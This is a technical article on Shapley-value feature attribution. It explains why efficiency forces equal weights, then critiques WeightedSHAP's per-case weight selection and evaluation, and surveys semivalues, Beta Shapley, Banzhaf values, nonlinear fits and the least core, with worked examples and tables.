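The first contribution, $\Delta_1$, is what the feature adds when no other feature is known, and the last, $\Delta_d$, is what it adds when all the others are known. Researchers have used each alone as a measure of importance, calling $\Delta_d$ "leave-one-out".

In the shared example, $f(x) = 1.5x_1 + x_2$ at $(0.5, -1)$ with a correlation of 0.6, each feature has only these two contributions:

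| Feature | First contribution | Last contribution | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1.05 | 1.65 | 1.35 |
| $x_2$ | −1.9 | −1.3 | −1.6 |
| Sum | −0.85 | 0.35 | −0.25 |

Only the last column satisfies efficiency.

### Why efficiency requires equal weights

Suppose we replace the plain average with a weighted one, $\sum_j w_j \Delta_j(x_i)$, where the weights are not negative and add up to 1. Let $\bar v_s$ be the average value of all coalitions of size $s$. The contributions of all features at step $j$ then add up to

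$$\sum_{i} \Delta_j(x_i) = d\,(\bar v_j - \bar v_{j-1}).$$

In the example, $\bar v_1$ is the average of 1.05 and −1.9, which is −0.425. The first contributions add up to 2 × (−0.425 − 0) = −0.85, and the last contributions add up to 2 × (−0.25 + 0.425) = 0.35.

In the weighted total, each intermediate average $\bar v_s$ appears twice, once with the factor $d\,w_s$ and once with $-d\,w_{s+1}$. Efficiency requires the total to depend only on the full and empty coalitions, whatever values the other coalitions have. The two factors must therefore cancel, which makes neighbouring weights equal and every weight $1/d$.

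Kwon and Zou argue that a ranking does not need efficiency. Multiplying every SHAP value by ten would make the sum ten times too large but leave the order unchanged. This is correct, but multiplying by ten keeps the weights equal, so it shows only that other weights are permissible. Whether other weights give a better ranking depends on what makes a ranking good.

Game theorists had questioned efficiency much earlier. In *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979) consider efficiency a natural requirement for dividing proceeds fairly, but not for describing a player's prospects in a given role.

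### Prediction recovery error

Kwon and Zou judge a ranking by how quickly its top features recover the model's prediction. They sort the features by the absolute size of their attributions and reveal them one at a time. Let $I_k$ be the set of the top $k$ features. The prediction recovery error, which they abbreviate as AUP because it is the area under a curve of errors, is

$$\mathrm{AUP} = \sum_{k=1}^{d} \bigl|f(x) - v(I_k)\bigr|.$$

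A lower AUP is better. The last term is always zero because all features are then known.

With two features, AUP depends only on which one comes first. In the shared example, the prediction is −0.25. Knowing only $x_1$, we would expect 1.05, an error of 1.3. Knowing only $x_2$, we would expect −1.9, an error of 1.65. Since $x_1$ leaves the smaller error, it should come first, but $x_2$ ranks first by absolute Shapley value (the values are 1.35 for $x_1$ and −1.6 for $x_2$).

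Putting enough weight on the last contribution reverses the order. If that contribution has weight $w$, the values are $1.05 + 0.6w$ for $x_1$ and $-1.9 + 0.6w$ for $x_2$, so $x_1$ has the larger absolute value once $w$ exceeds about 0.71. At $w = 0.75$, for example, the values are 1.5 and −1.45.

These values add up to 0.05, not −0.25. Multiplying both by −5 would restore the right sum, but it would also reverse their signs, giving −7.5 and 7.25. The reweighted values can rank the features, but they no longer divide the prediction among them.

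With two features, ranking by last contributions always gives the best (lowest) possible AUP by construction. The last contribution of $x_1$ is $f(x) - v(\{2\})$, which is the recovery error of $x_2$ apart from its sign, so a large last contribution for one feature is a large error for the other.

The example also shows a weakness of AUP. With no features known, the expected output is the average prediction of 0, which is off by only 0.25. Learning either feature alone makes the estimate much worse, because the two features nearly cancel out. AUP starts counting only after the first feature is known, so it favors $x_1$ for being the less misleading of the two. A user might still prefer $x_2$, because it gives the expected output the right sign.

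### How often the two-feature ranking fails

Kwon and Zou map where the Shapley value ranks the wrong feature first for two models, $1.5x_1 + x_2$ and $0.5x_1 + x_2$, at correlations of 0.2 and 0.6. All four maps contain such a region, and for both models it is larger at the higher correlation.

A simple condition describes these regions. When the average prediction is 0, the Shapley ranking has the higher AUP exactly when the last contributions add up to a number with the opposite sign from the prediction. In the shared example, the two numbers are 0.35 and −0.25. For normally distributed features, the condition gives the share of cases that fall in each region:

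| Model | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| $1.5x_1 + x_2$ | 2.5% | 9% |
| $0.5x_1 + x_2$ | 4% | 13% |

Choosing by Shapley value therefore gives the feature with the lower recovery error in at least 86 percent of cases, even at the higher correlation. For $1.5x_1 + x_2$, the exceptions are cases like the shared example, where the features move the prediction in opposite directions.

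In a linear model, this problem doesn't arise if the features are independent, or if marginal SHAP is used, even when the features are correlated. Each feature then adds the same amount to every coalition, so changing the weights can't change the ranking.

### A formula for linear models

With more features, the number of possible rankings grows too quickly to check them all. Kwon and Zou therefore derive an exact formula for the contributions in a linear model with normally distributed features. For $d$ features with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and the same correlation $\rho$ between every pair, it can be written as

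$$
\begin{aligned}
\Delta_j(x_i) ={}& \beta_i x_i + a_j\,\frac{d-j}{d-1}\;x_i\sum_{l \neq i}\beta_l - b_j\,\frac{j-1}{d-1}\;\beta_i\sum_{k \neq i}x_k \\
&- (b_j - a_j)\,\frac{(j-1)(d-j)}{(d-1)(d-2)}\sum_{k \neq l}x_k\beta_l,
\end{aligned}
$$

where

$$a_j = \frac{\rho}{1+\rho(j-1)}, \qquad b_j = \frac{\rho}{1+\rho(j-2)},$$

and the last sum leaves out feature $i$. That sum is empty when there are only two features.

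The first term is the marginal SHAP value. The second is what $x_i$ reveals about features that are still unknown. The third subtracts what the known features had already revealed about $x_i$. The fourth corrects for the fact that, once $x_i$ is known, the other known features matter less for predicting the unknown ones.

At the two ends the formula becomes much simpler:

$$\Delta_1(x_i) = x_i\Bigl(\beta_i + \rho\sum_{l \neq i}\beta_l\Bigr), \qquad \Delta_d(x_i) = \beta_i\Bigl(x_i - \frac{\rho}{1+\rho(d-2)}\sum_{k \neq i}x_k\Bigr).$$

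When a feature is added first, its contribution includes everything that $x_i$ reveals about the other features. When it is added last, its contribution is its coefficient times the difference between $x_i$ and the value expected given the other features. A feature with a coefficient of zero can therefore receive credit when it is added first, but gets none when it is added last.

Kwon and Zou's full theorem also covers features that form several independent clusters, each with its own correlation. Every contribution is then a matrix product of the instance, a fixed matrix and the coefficients, and so is the Shapley value. The product of the matrix and the coefficients is the same for every instance, so computing it once is enough.

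### A simulation with 100 features

Kwon and Zou used the formula to compare rankings for 100 equally correlated features. The first 20 features affected the outcome, with coefficients falling from 1 to 0.81 in steps of 0.01, and the other 80 had no effect. They fitted a linear regression to 10,000 cases with random noise in the outcome. They then ranked the features for 100 new cases by first contribution, last contribution and Shapley value.

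At correlations of both 0.2 and 0.6, ranking features by their last contributions reduced the recovery error fastest, and ranking them by their first contributions reduced it slowest. The Shapley ranking was in between, and the gap between it and the last-contribution ranking was larger at 0.6.

The formula explains this order. The table shows how much each measure rises when a feature's own value rises by one, using the true coefficients and a correlation of 0.6:

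| Measure | For the 80 irrelevant features | For the 20 relevant features |
|---|---|---|
| First contribution | 10.9 | 11.2 to 11.3 |
| Shapley value | 0.63 | 1.4 to 1.6 |
| Last contribution | 0 | 0.81 to 1 |

The first contributions rank features almost entirely by how far each is from its mean, so they hardly distinguish relevant features from irrelevant ones. The Shapley value separates the two groups better, but an irrelevant feature with an extreme value can still outrank a relevant one with an ordinary value. The last contributions almost always rank relevant features first.

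This setting suits the last contribution well, since most features are irrelevant and no feature is close to being a copy of another. Copies reverse the result. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two perfect sensors, $x_3$ is independent of them, all three features have mean 0, and the model is $x_1 + 0.1x_3$. At (1, 1, 1), the prediction is 1.1. Each sensor has a last contribution of zero, because the other sensor has already revealed its reading. Ranking by last contributions therefore puts $x_3$ first, although it accounts for only 0.1 of the prediction:

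| Ranking by | Values of $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ | Errors as features are revealed | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0 | 0.2 |
| Last contribution | 0, 0, 0.1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |

As two features get closer to being copies of each other, their last contributions shrink towards zero, even if the model depends heavily on the information they share. Higher correlation is therefore not always a reason to prefer the last contribution.

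### Why the last contribution is hard to estimate

The formula gives exact contributions only for linear models with normally distributed features. Otherwise, one has to estimate the conditional value function. To see how well this works, Kwon and Zou trained a surrogate on the simulated data and compared its estimates with the exact contributions. At both correlations, the relative error was largest for the last contribution.

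One reason is that only one coalition contains all the other features. Every random order that puts a feature last therefore gives the same comparison, so drawing more orders does not reduce the surrogate's error in that last contribution. The middle contributions average over many more coalitions, about $5 \times 10^{28}$ for coalitions of 49 features, and even a sample of these lets some of the surrogate's errors cancel out.

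The first contribution also comes from a single comparison, but it is much larger. At a correlation of 0.6, its standard deviation is about 11, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for the last contribution of a relevant feature. A surrogate error of 0.5 would hardly affect the first contribution but could exceed the last.

The measure of error also exaggerates the difference. Kwon and Zou divide the gap between the true and estimated values by whichever is larger in absolute value. The true last contributions of the 80 irrelevant features are close to zero, so even a small mistake gives a relative error close to 1, unless the estimate is just as close to zero.

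In the simulation with a correlation of 0.6, Kwon and Zou report an average AUP of 1.49 for the last contribution and 1.65 for the Shapley value, with estimation errors of 9.23 and 6.16 respectively. Equal weights thus gave a worse ranking but a more stable estimate. They therefore argue for a compromise that favours large coalitions without relying on the last contribution alone.

### Semivalues

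Any weighted average of the $\Delta_j$ with fixed, non-negative weights that add up to 1 is a semivalue. Semivalues satisfy additivity, symmetry and the dummy axiom, and they never give a negative share to a feature that never lowers a coalition's value. By the argument about weights, the Shapley value is the only semivalue that also satisfies efficiency.

One can think of a semivalue as a feature's average marginal contribution to random coalitions. To form each coalition, we draw a probability $t$, then include each of the other features independently with probability $t$. Dubey and colleagues prove that every semivalue defined consistently for any number of players has this form, and that they differ only in the distribution of $t$, which is uniform between 0 and 1 for the Shapley value and always 1 for the last contribution.

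The Banzhaf value, named after a lawyer who studied voting power in the 1960s, sets $t$ to 1/2, which makes every coalition equally likely:

$$\phi_i^{\text{Banzhaf}} = \frac{1}{2^{d-1}}\sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\} \setminus \{i\}} \bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr).$$

Most coalitions are medium-sized, so this formula favours contributions to those coalitions. With 100 features, about 95 percent of the weight falls on coalitions of 40 to 59 features. The Shapley value instead gives a single very small or very large coalition much more weight than a single medium-sized one.

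Beta Shapley draws $t$ from a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. Its two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, give the weights

$$w_j = \binom{d-1}{j-1}\,\frac{B(j+\beta-1,\; d-j+\alpha)}{B(\alpha, \beta)},$$

where $B$ is the beta function and $\beta$ is not a model coefficient. A larger $\alpha$ favours small coalitions and a larger $\beta$ favours large ones. With four features, the weights are:

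| Method | No others known | One known | Two known | Three known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, or Beta(1, 1) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Banzhaf | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Beta(2, 1) | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Beta(1, 2) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Beta(1, 4) | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Last contribution | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With two features, the Banzhaf value equals the Shapley value, and Beta Shapley gives a weight of $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$ to the contribution a feature makes when it is added last. In the shared example, Beta(1, 2) gives 1.45 for $x_1$ and −1.5 for $x_2$, which still ranks $x_2$ first. Beta(1, 3) gives 1.5 for $x_1$ and −1.45 for $x_2$, which ranks $x_1$ first.

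Kwon and Zou (2021) first developed these weights in *Beta Shapley* to measure the value of training data. In that setting, the players are data points, and the value of a coalition is the accuracy of a model trained on it. Adding one point to a large training set changes the model very little, so the contributions to large coalitions are mostly noise. Kwon and Zou deliberately mislabelled 10 percent of the points in sets of 200. The contributions of these points to small coalitions differed clearly from those of correctly labelled points, but the difference disappeared in coalitions of more than about 150 points. Data valuation therefore calls for more weight on small coalitions, whereas the simulation with 100 features favoured large ones.

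### Kernel SHAP's weights

Kernel SHAP also weights coalitions by size, which can look like the same idea. Lundberg and Lee fit a linear regression to the values of the coalitions, giving each coalition $S$ the weight

$$\pi(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}.$$

With four features, the weight is 0.25 for each coalition of one or three features and 0.125 for each coalition of two. It is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, so the regression must fit these exactly, which enforces efficiency.

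These weights apply to the values of coalitions, not to marginal contributions. Lundberg and Lee chose them so that the regression returns the ordinary Shapley value. In the shared example, the regression finds the two numbers that add up to −0.25 and are as close as possible to 1.05 and −1.9, the values with one feature known. Raising both by 0.3 gives 1.35 and −1.6, the Shapley values.

Other regression weights can produce other semivalues. *Kernel Banzhaf* (Liu, Witter and colleagues, 2024) proves that a regression with equal weights for all coalitions returns the Banzhaf values if known features are coded as 1/2 and unknown ones as −1/2.

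Giving up efficiency can make estimation harder. In Kernel SHAP, the sum of the Shapley values is known in advance. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) point out in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* that similar regressions for other semivalues typically have to estimate this sum, which adds another source of error.

### No single best set of weights

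*Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared semivalues on 12 datasets with small boosted-tree models. Its measure, which differs from AUP, adds up the expected outputs as features are revealed from the highest attribution to the lowest, so rankings that raise the output quickly score higher. The Banzhaf value scored higher than the best of ten versions of Beta Shapley on eight datasets and lower on four. The ten versions included the ordinary Shapley value, so the Banzhaf value also beat that on at least eight datasets. Many of the differences were small, such as 10.32 against 10.28.

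Even with different weights, a semivalue cannot reliably compare every pair of feature sets. Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *TreeGrad-Ranker*, consider the task of finding a set of features that gives a high output when only those features are known and a low output when only the remaining features are known. They prove that for any attribution method that is linear in the value function, which includes every semivalue, no rule based on the attributions can, in the worst case, do better than a coin toss at telling which of two sets is better. This is because a semivalue compresses the $2^d$ coalition values of a game with $d$ features into $d$ numbers, and the weights affect which information is kept but most of it is always lost.

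## WeightedSHAP and later reweighting methods

Since no single set of weights suits every model, Kwon and Zou propose trying several and keeping the one that works best. The user defines "best" by choosing a utility, a score for a ranking of the features. Kwon and Zou mainly use the prediction recovery error (AUP), where lower is better. WeightedSHAP then has four steps:

1. Train a surrogate network to estimate the conditional value function. Kwon and Zou set aside 10 percent of the data for this.
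2. For the case to be explained, add the features one at a time in many random orders, and average what each feature adds at each position. With $d$ features, this gives $d$ contributions $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_d$ per feature.
3. Combine each feature's contributions with 13 different sets of weights. The candidates are the first contribution alone, the last contribution alone, the ordinary Shapley value and ten other versions of Beta Shapley. These range from Beta(32, 1), which strongly favours small coalitions, to Beta(1, 32), which strongly favours large ones.
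4. Rank the features by absolute value under each candidate, score each ranking, and keep the best candidate.

Almost all the computation goes into estimating the contributions, which ordinary Shapley estimation also requires. On a fraud-detection dataset, this step took 20.7 seconds per case, and choosing the weights took 0.18 seconds.

### A separate choice for each case

Kwon and Zou write the best weights as a function of the utility and the list of candidates, which could mean one choice for a whole dataset. But their pseudocode scores each candidate on a single case, and so does their code. In the copy of the code on uithub, a loop goes through the test cases and keeps the candidate with the lowest AUP for each. (The code lists 13 candidates, while the paper's appendix names only 12 and leaves out Beta(32, 1).)

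The shared example, $f(x) = 1.5x_1 + x_2$ at $(0.5, -1)$ with a correlation of 0.6, shows how the choice works. With exact conditional values, five of the candidates give:

| Candidate | Value of $x_1$ | Value of $x_2$ | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contribution | 1.05 | −1.9 | 1.65 |
| Shapley value | 1.35 | −1.6 | 1.65 |
| Beta(1, 2) | 1.45 | −1.5 | 1.65 |
| Beta(1, 4) | 1.53 | −1.42 | 1.3 |
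| Last contribution | 1.65 | −1.3 | 1.3 |

WeightedSHAP therefore ranks $x_1$ first. But AUP depends only on the order of the features, so all the candidates that put $x_1$ first have the same score. These are Beta(1, 4), Beta(1, 8), Beta(1, 16), Beta(1, 32) and the last contribution. The code keeps the first of these on its list and returns (1.53, −1.42). The pseudocode replaces the current choice whenever a later candidate is at least as good, so with the same list it would return (1.65, −1.3). These pairs add up to 0.11 and 0.35, but the prediction is −0.25.

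At the point (1, 1), all 13 candidates rank $x_1$ first, so they tie. The code returns the first contributions, (2.1, 1.9), which add up to 4, although the prediction is 2.5. Ordinary conditional SHAP gives $x_1$ the same value, 1.35, at both points. WeightedSHAP gives it 2.1 at (1, 1) and 1.53 at the other point, only because the code happened to use different weights.

Complete ties are less likely with many features, but the values still aren't comparable between patients. Many common SHAP plots rely on such comparisons, for example by showing one feature's values for all patients or averaging them into a global ranking. With WeightedSHAP, these plots would mix differences between patients with differences between weights.

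### Results on the measure it optimises

In the simulation with 100 features and a correlation of 0.6, WeightedSHAP had an average AUP of 0.77, about half the AUP of the Shapley value (1.65) and the last contribution (1.49). Its estimation error, 7.90, was between theirs. Kwon and Zou conclude that it strikes a good balance between contributions that are informative and those that are easy to estimate.

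The low AUP may also result from choosing weights separately for each case. Suppose one set of weights has errors of 1 and 2 on two cases, and another has errors of 2 and 1. Both average 1.5, but picking the better set for each case gives an average of 1. Kwon and Zou do not report the AUP of the best single set of weights for all 100 test cases, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from better weights and how much from choosing among 13 sets for each case.

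They also tested the method with boosted-tree models on eight real datasets. Four were regression datasets, covering abalone, Boston house prices, noise from aircraft wings and white wine, and four were classification datasets, including the fraud data. WeightedSHAP recovered the predictions faster than the Shapley value and a third method, MCI, on all eight. Results were similar with linear models and on four further classification datasets.

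WeightedSHAP's AUP cannot be higher than the Shapley value's, because the Shapley value is one of the candidates. Only the size of the improvement is therefore informative. The guarantee applies only to the sum of the errors, so WeightedSHAP could have had a larger error for some numbers of revealed features, but Kwon and Zou's curves show a lower error throughout.

The data may also have favoured weights other than the Shapley value's. Kwon and Zou tripled the number of features in each dataset by adding synthetic columns correlated with the real ones but with no direct link to the outcome. At least two-thirds of the features were therefore irrelevant by design. In the simulation, where large coalitions gave the best rankings, 80 of the 100 features were also irrelevant. They say that adding the synthetic columns did not affect their main result.

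### Are the other measures independent?

Kwon and Zou also checked how well the top-ranked features predict the true outcome, something WeightedSHAP does not optimise directly. They used mean squared error for regression and AUC for classification. AUC is the probability that a random positive case, such as a fraud, gets a higher score than a random negative one.

On the wing-noise data, WeightedSHAP reached a squared error of 0.53 with 10 of the 15 features. On the fraud data, it reached an AUC of 0.995 with 14 features. The Shapley ranking did not match either result with any number of features. Kwon and Zou attribute the difference to WeightedSHAP's better ordering of the features.

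But once all features are known, their order no longer matters and every method gives the same prediction. So if the Shapley ranking never reached 0.53, the full set of 15 features didn't either. Ten features therefore predicted the outcome better than all 15, which a better order alone does not explain.

The way WeightedSHAP chooses its weights probably makes its top features look more predictive than they are. Suppose the model predicts 0.8 from all the features, and the expected output given only the top features is 0.3 for one candidate weighting and 0.8 for another. WeightedSHAP picks the second. If the model is accurate, the second candidate's top features then also appear to predict the outcome well, but they were chosen using the full prediction, which depends on features that have not been revealed. In the published code, a surrogate model supplies every point on the curves of predictive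 performance, including the last, where all the features are revealed. If the surrogate is less accurate than the boosted trees, selecting features that move its output towards the trees' prediction can make it more accurate than it is with all the features.

For the same reason, these measures are not an independent test. When a model is accurate, any method that comes close to its predictions also comes close to the outcomes. The code also uses the same surrogate to estimate the contributions and score the rankings, so a candidate can score best because it fits that surrogate's errors. A stricter test would be to choose one set of weights on some cases, apply it to others, and score the rankings with a second surrogate.

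Another problem with the AUC of 0.995 is that the code copies the rare frauds until both classes are the same size, and only then splits the data into training and test sets. Copies of the same fraud can therefore appear in both sets. This inflates the accuracy for every ranking method, so it matters less for the comparison between them.

Kwon and Zou ran two other tests, one removing the most important features first and the other filling in unknown features with their averages. WeightedSHAP did better in most settings, but Kwon and Zou had changed its utility to match each test. They acknowledge that no single method does well at both adding and removing features, and they consider WeightedSHAP's ability to adapt an advantage. This adaptability also means one prediction can have several "best" explanations, depending on the test.

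Kwon and Zou also compared the methods visually. They trained a network that recognised handwritten digits with 98.6 percent accuracy and mapped the 10 percent of pixels with the largest attributions. For one image of a nine, WeightedSHAP highlighted the last stroke, which distinguishes a nine from a zero, while SHAP missed it. In another image, SHAP gave scattered negative values that WeightedSHAP did not. They chose images on which the two methods' AUPs differed greatly, so the examples don't show how often such differences occur.

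### What reweighting leaves unchanged

WeightedSHAP uses the conditional value function, so it can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. Suppose the model returns $x_1$, the correlation with $x_2$ is 0.6, and both features equal 1. Conditional SHAP gives the unused $x_2$ a value of 0.3. All 13 candidate weightings rank $x_1$ first and tie, so the published code returns each feature's contribution when it is added first, which gives $x_2$ a value of 0.6. Only the weighting that uses each feature's contribution when it is added last gives $x_2$ zero. The ranking is correct, but for someone checking whether the model uses $x_2$, a value of 0.6 is more misleading than conditional SHAP's 0.3.

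Reweighting does not give the values a causal meaning either. In Carriero and colleagues' simulation of kidney disease, insulin has no effect on the kidneys, but a ranking designed to recover the model's prediction from as few features as possible would probably still put it near the top.

Two analysts with different utilities can rank the same features differently for the same prediction, and each ranking can be optimal under its own utility. An analyst who dislikes a ranking could try other utilities until a sensitive feature moves down the list. Readers therefore need to know the utility, the candidate weights and the weights used for each case, as well as the value function. Kwon and Zou accept that there is no agreed measure of a good attribution and expect different uses to need different weights.

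### Faster methods that keep the weighted average

Twenty seconds per case is too slow for a service that explains thousands of predictions. *FW-Shapley* (Panda, Tandon and Balasubramanian, 2025) keeps the weighted average but trains a neural network to output it directly. An earlier method, FastSHAP, does this for ordinary Shapley values. For images, FW-Shapley uses a U-Net, a network that turns the input image into a map of attributions.

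Training needs no examples of correct attributions. The network learns to output values $\psi_i$ that make the sum

$$v(\emptyset) + \sum_{i \in S}\psi_i$$

as close as possible to $v(S)$ for random coalitions $S$, where the choice of Beta weights determines how often each coalition size occurs. One network therefore learns one set of weights and uses it for every image. Panda and colleagues choose from eight Beta settings, which do not include the Shapley value.

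After training, FW-Shapley explained 1,000 images in 1.42 seconds, the same time as FastSHAP, while Integrated Gradients took 147 seconds. Panda and colleagues also revealed pixels in order of importance and measured how accurately a classifier recognised the images. On this measure, FW-Shapley scored 27 percent higher than FastSHAP on average. This supports using unequal weights even when they are not chosen separately for each case, although the comparison did not include WeightedSHAP.

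The proof that this training returns the right values assumes that neighbouring coalition sizes have nearly equal weights. Panda and colleagues argue that this holds for all sizes when there are many more features than the largest Beta parameter, 16. Their own formula contradicts this. For Beta(1, $\beta$), the ratio of each weight to the previous one is

$$\frac{w_k}{w_{k-1}} = \frac{k+\beta-2}{k-1}.$$

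With $\beta = 16$, the second weight is 16 times the first, however many features there are. This may do little harm for images with a thousand pixels, because the smallest coalitions then have almost no weight. The approximation would be poor for a table with ten columns. Li and colleagues cite a theorem that a similar regression, with slightly different weights on the coalitions, returns any semivalue exactly, apart from a constant added to every feature's value.

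Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, also keep the weighted average and try to estimate it from fewer coalitions. Their method, EASE, uses a first batch of coalitions to fit a simple approximation of the value function and choose which coalitions to sample next. It then uses this second batch to correct the approximation. With the same number of model evaluations, its error was smaller than that of existing methods across a range of weights. The user must still choose the weights. EASE also reduces only the error from sampling coalitions, not the surrogate's errors, which make the last contribution hard to estimate.

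### Replacing the average with a best fit

Li and colleagues give up the weighted average. They look for one number per feature, $a_i$, and a constant $b$ such that adding up the numbers reproduces the value of every coalition as closely as possible:

$$\min_{a,\,b}\; \sum_{S} \Bigl|\, b + \sum_{i \in S} a_i - v(S) \,\Bigr|^p.$$

With $p = 2$, the solution is the Banzhaf value, which is a weighted average of marginal contributions. For any other $p$ above 1, the solution with three or more features is not a fixed average of these contributions. A larger $p$ penalises large errors more heavily, and as $p$ tends to infinity only the largest error counts. These methods drop efficiency and additivity, but they still treat interchangeable features equally and give zero to a feature that adds nothing to any coalition.

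Dropping additivity is deliberate. Li and colleagues constructed two four-player games in which the Shapley value gives the best possible ranking, judged by how quickly the game's value rises as players join in ranked order. When they added the two games, the Shapley value gave the worst possible ranking. This matters for tree ensembles because SHAP software often explains each tree separately and adds up the results.

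Li and colleagues also ran six nonlinear methods on the 12 datasets they had used to compare the Banzhaf value with Beta Shapley. A nonlinear method ranked the features best on ten datasets, and a version of Beta Shapley did on the other two. The advantage was large on some datasets, such as 2.59 against 1.85 for recognising letters, and negligible on others, such as 3.38 against 3.37 for credit data.

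The best method differed between datasets, so the count of ten again benefits from choosing the method after seeing the results. The version with $p = 5$ alone beat all the weighted averages on eight of the 12 datasets. The experiment used the path-dependent value function for trees, which is a rough estimate of the conditional one. It did not include WeightedSHAP's separate choice of weights for each case, so it does not show which of the two approaches ranks features better.

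With two features, every version with $p$ above 1 returns the Shapley values, so the extra flexibility disappears. In the shared example, they would all give (1.35, −1.6) and rank $x_2$ first. With more features, the fit needs the value of every coalition or a large sample of them. Li and colleagues used all coalitions for datasets with fewer than 20 features and sampled 1,000 coalitions per feature for those with more than 30. TreeGrad-Ranker, by three of the same researchers, develops another class of nonlinear methods, which optimise the ranking measure directly.

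### The least core

The least core, another idea from cooperative game theory, drops averaging but keeps efficiency. It divides the total so that no coalition receives much less than it could earn by itself. For a division $a$, this means finding the smallest $\varepsilon \ge 0$ for which

$$\sum_{i \in S} a_i \ge v(S) - \varepsilon \quad \text{for every coalition } S,$$

while all the shares add up to the total.

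*Seeing Through Distractions* (Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera, October 2026) applies the least core to image features called contextual distractors. These lower the score of the correct class when added to the rest of the image, but may raise it when little else is visible. An average over coalitions can therefore give such a feature positive credit. In the least core, the feature's share cannot exceed its contribution when added last plus $\varepsilon$, because the rest of the image must receive at least its own value minus $\varepsilon$.

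To test this, Nagarajan and colleagues trained networks to recognise dogs, cats and birds after adding a red marker to every dog image and 30 percent of the cat images. They then selected cat images in which the marker raised the cat score when little of the cat was visible and lowered it when much of the cat was visible. The average attributions to the marker's patches were:

| Network | Shapley value | Banzhaf value | Least core |
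|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.220 | 0.076 | 0.041 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.419 | 0.355 | −0.221 |

Reweighting had a similar effect when the marker was treated as one player and the weighting changed from Beta(4, 1) to Beta(1, 4), which favours large coalitions. For ViT-B/16, the marker's credit fell from 1.331 above its least-core share to 0.069 above it. For ResNet-50, it went from 0.479 above to 0.171 below.

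Nagarajan and colleagues found the same pattern in ordinary photographs. In one image of a flagpole, adding the flag to a largely visible scene lowered the flagpole score from 9.87 to 7.05. The Shapley value still gave the flag 3.76, while the least core gave it 1.77. Across 354 such regions for ResNet-50, the average was 2.34 for the Shapley value and 1.26 for the least core. For randomly placed regions, the least core gave slightly more credit than the Shapley value, so it does not assign less credit everywhere. But the researchers had selected the 354 regions because their effect changed from positive to negative, which is when the theory predicts a gap.

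Whether the red marker should get less credit depends on the question being asked. ResNet-50 clearly reacts to the marker. Its average effect on the cat score ranges from about +0.35 to −0.37, depending on how much of the cat is visible, and an attribution of 0.041 could lead an auditor to overlook that. The experiments also replace hidden patches with a fixed colour, so some of the marker's effect when few patches are visible may reflect the network's response to unrealistic inputs.

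The least core may also contain many solutions. In the shared example, $\varepsilon$ is 0, and every division from (1.05, −1.3) to (1.65, −1.9) qualifies. Efficiency requires the values to add up to −0.25, so when $x_1$ has a positive value, the value of $x_2$ must be larger in absolute terms. All of these divisions therefore rank $x_2$ first, and the least core cannot produce the ranking that WeightedSHAP selects here.

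For the photographs, Nagarajan and colleagues obtained a single answer by choosing the solution with the smallest sum of squares. The number of constraints doubles with each added feature, so they sampled several thousand coalitions instead of checking them all. Kera and colleagues found in a related paper that this sampling can make it harder to identify harmful features, which is the purpose for which Nagarajan and colleagues propose the method.
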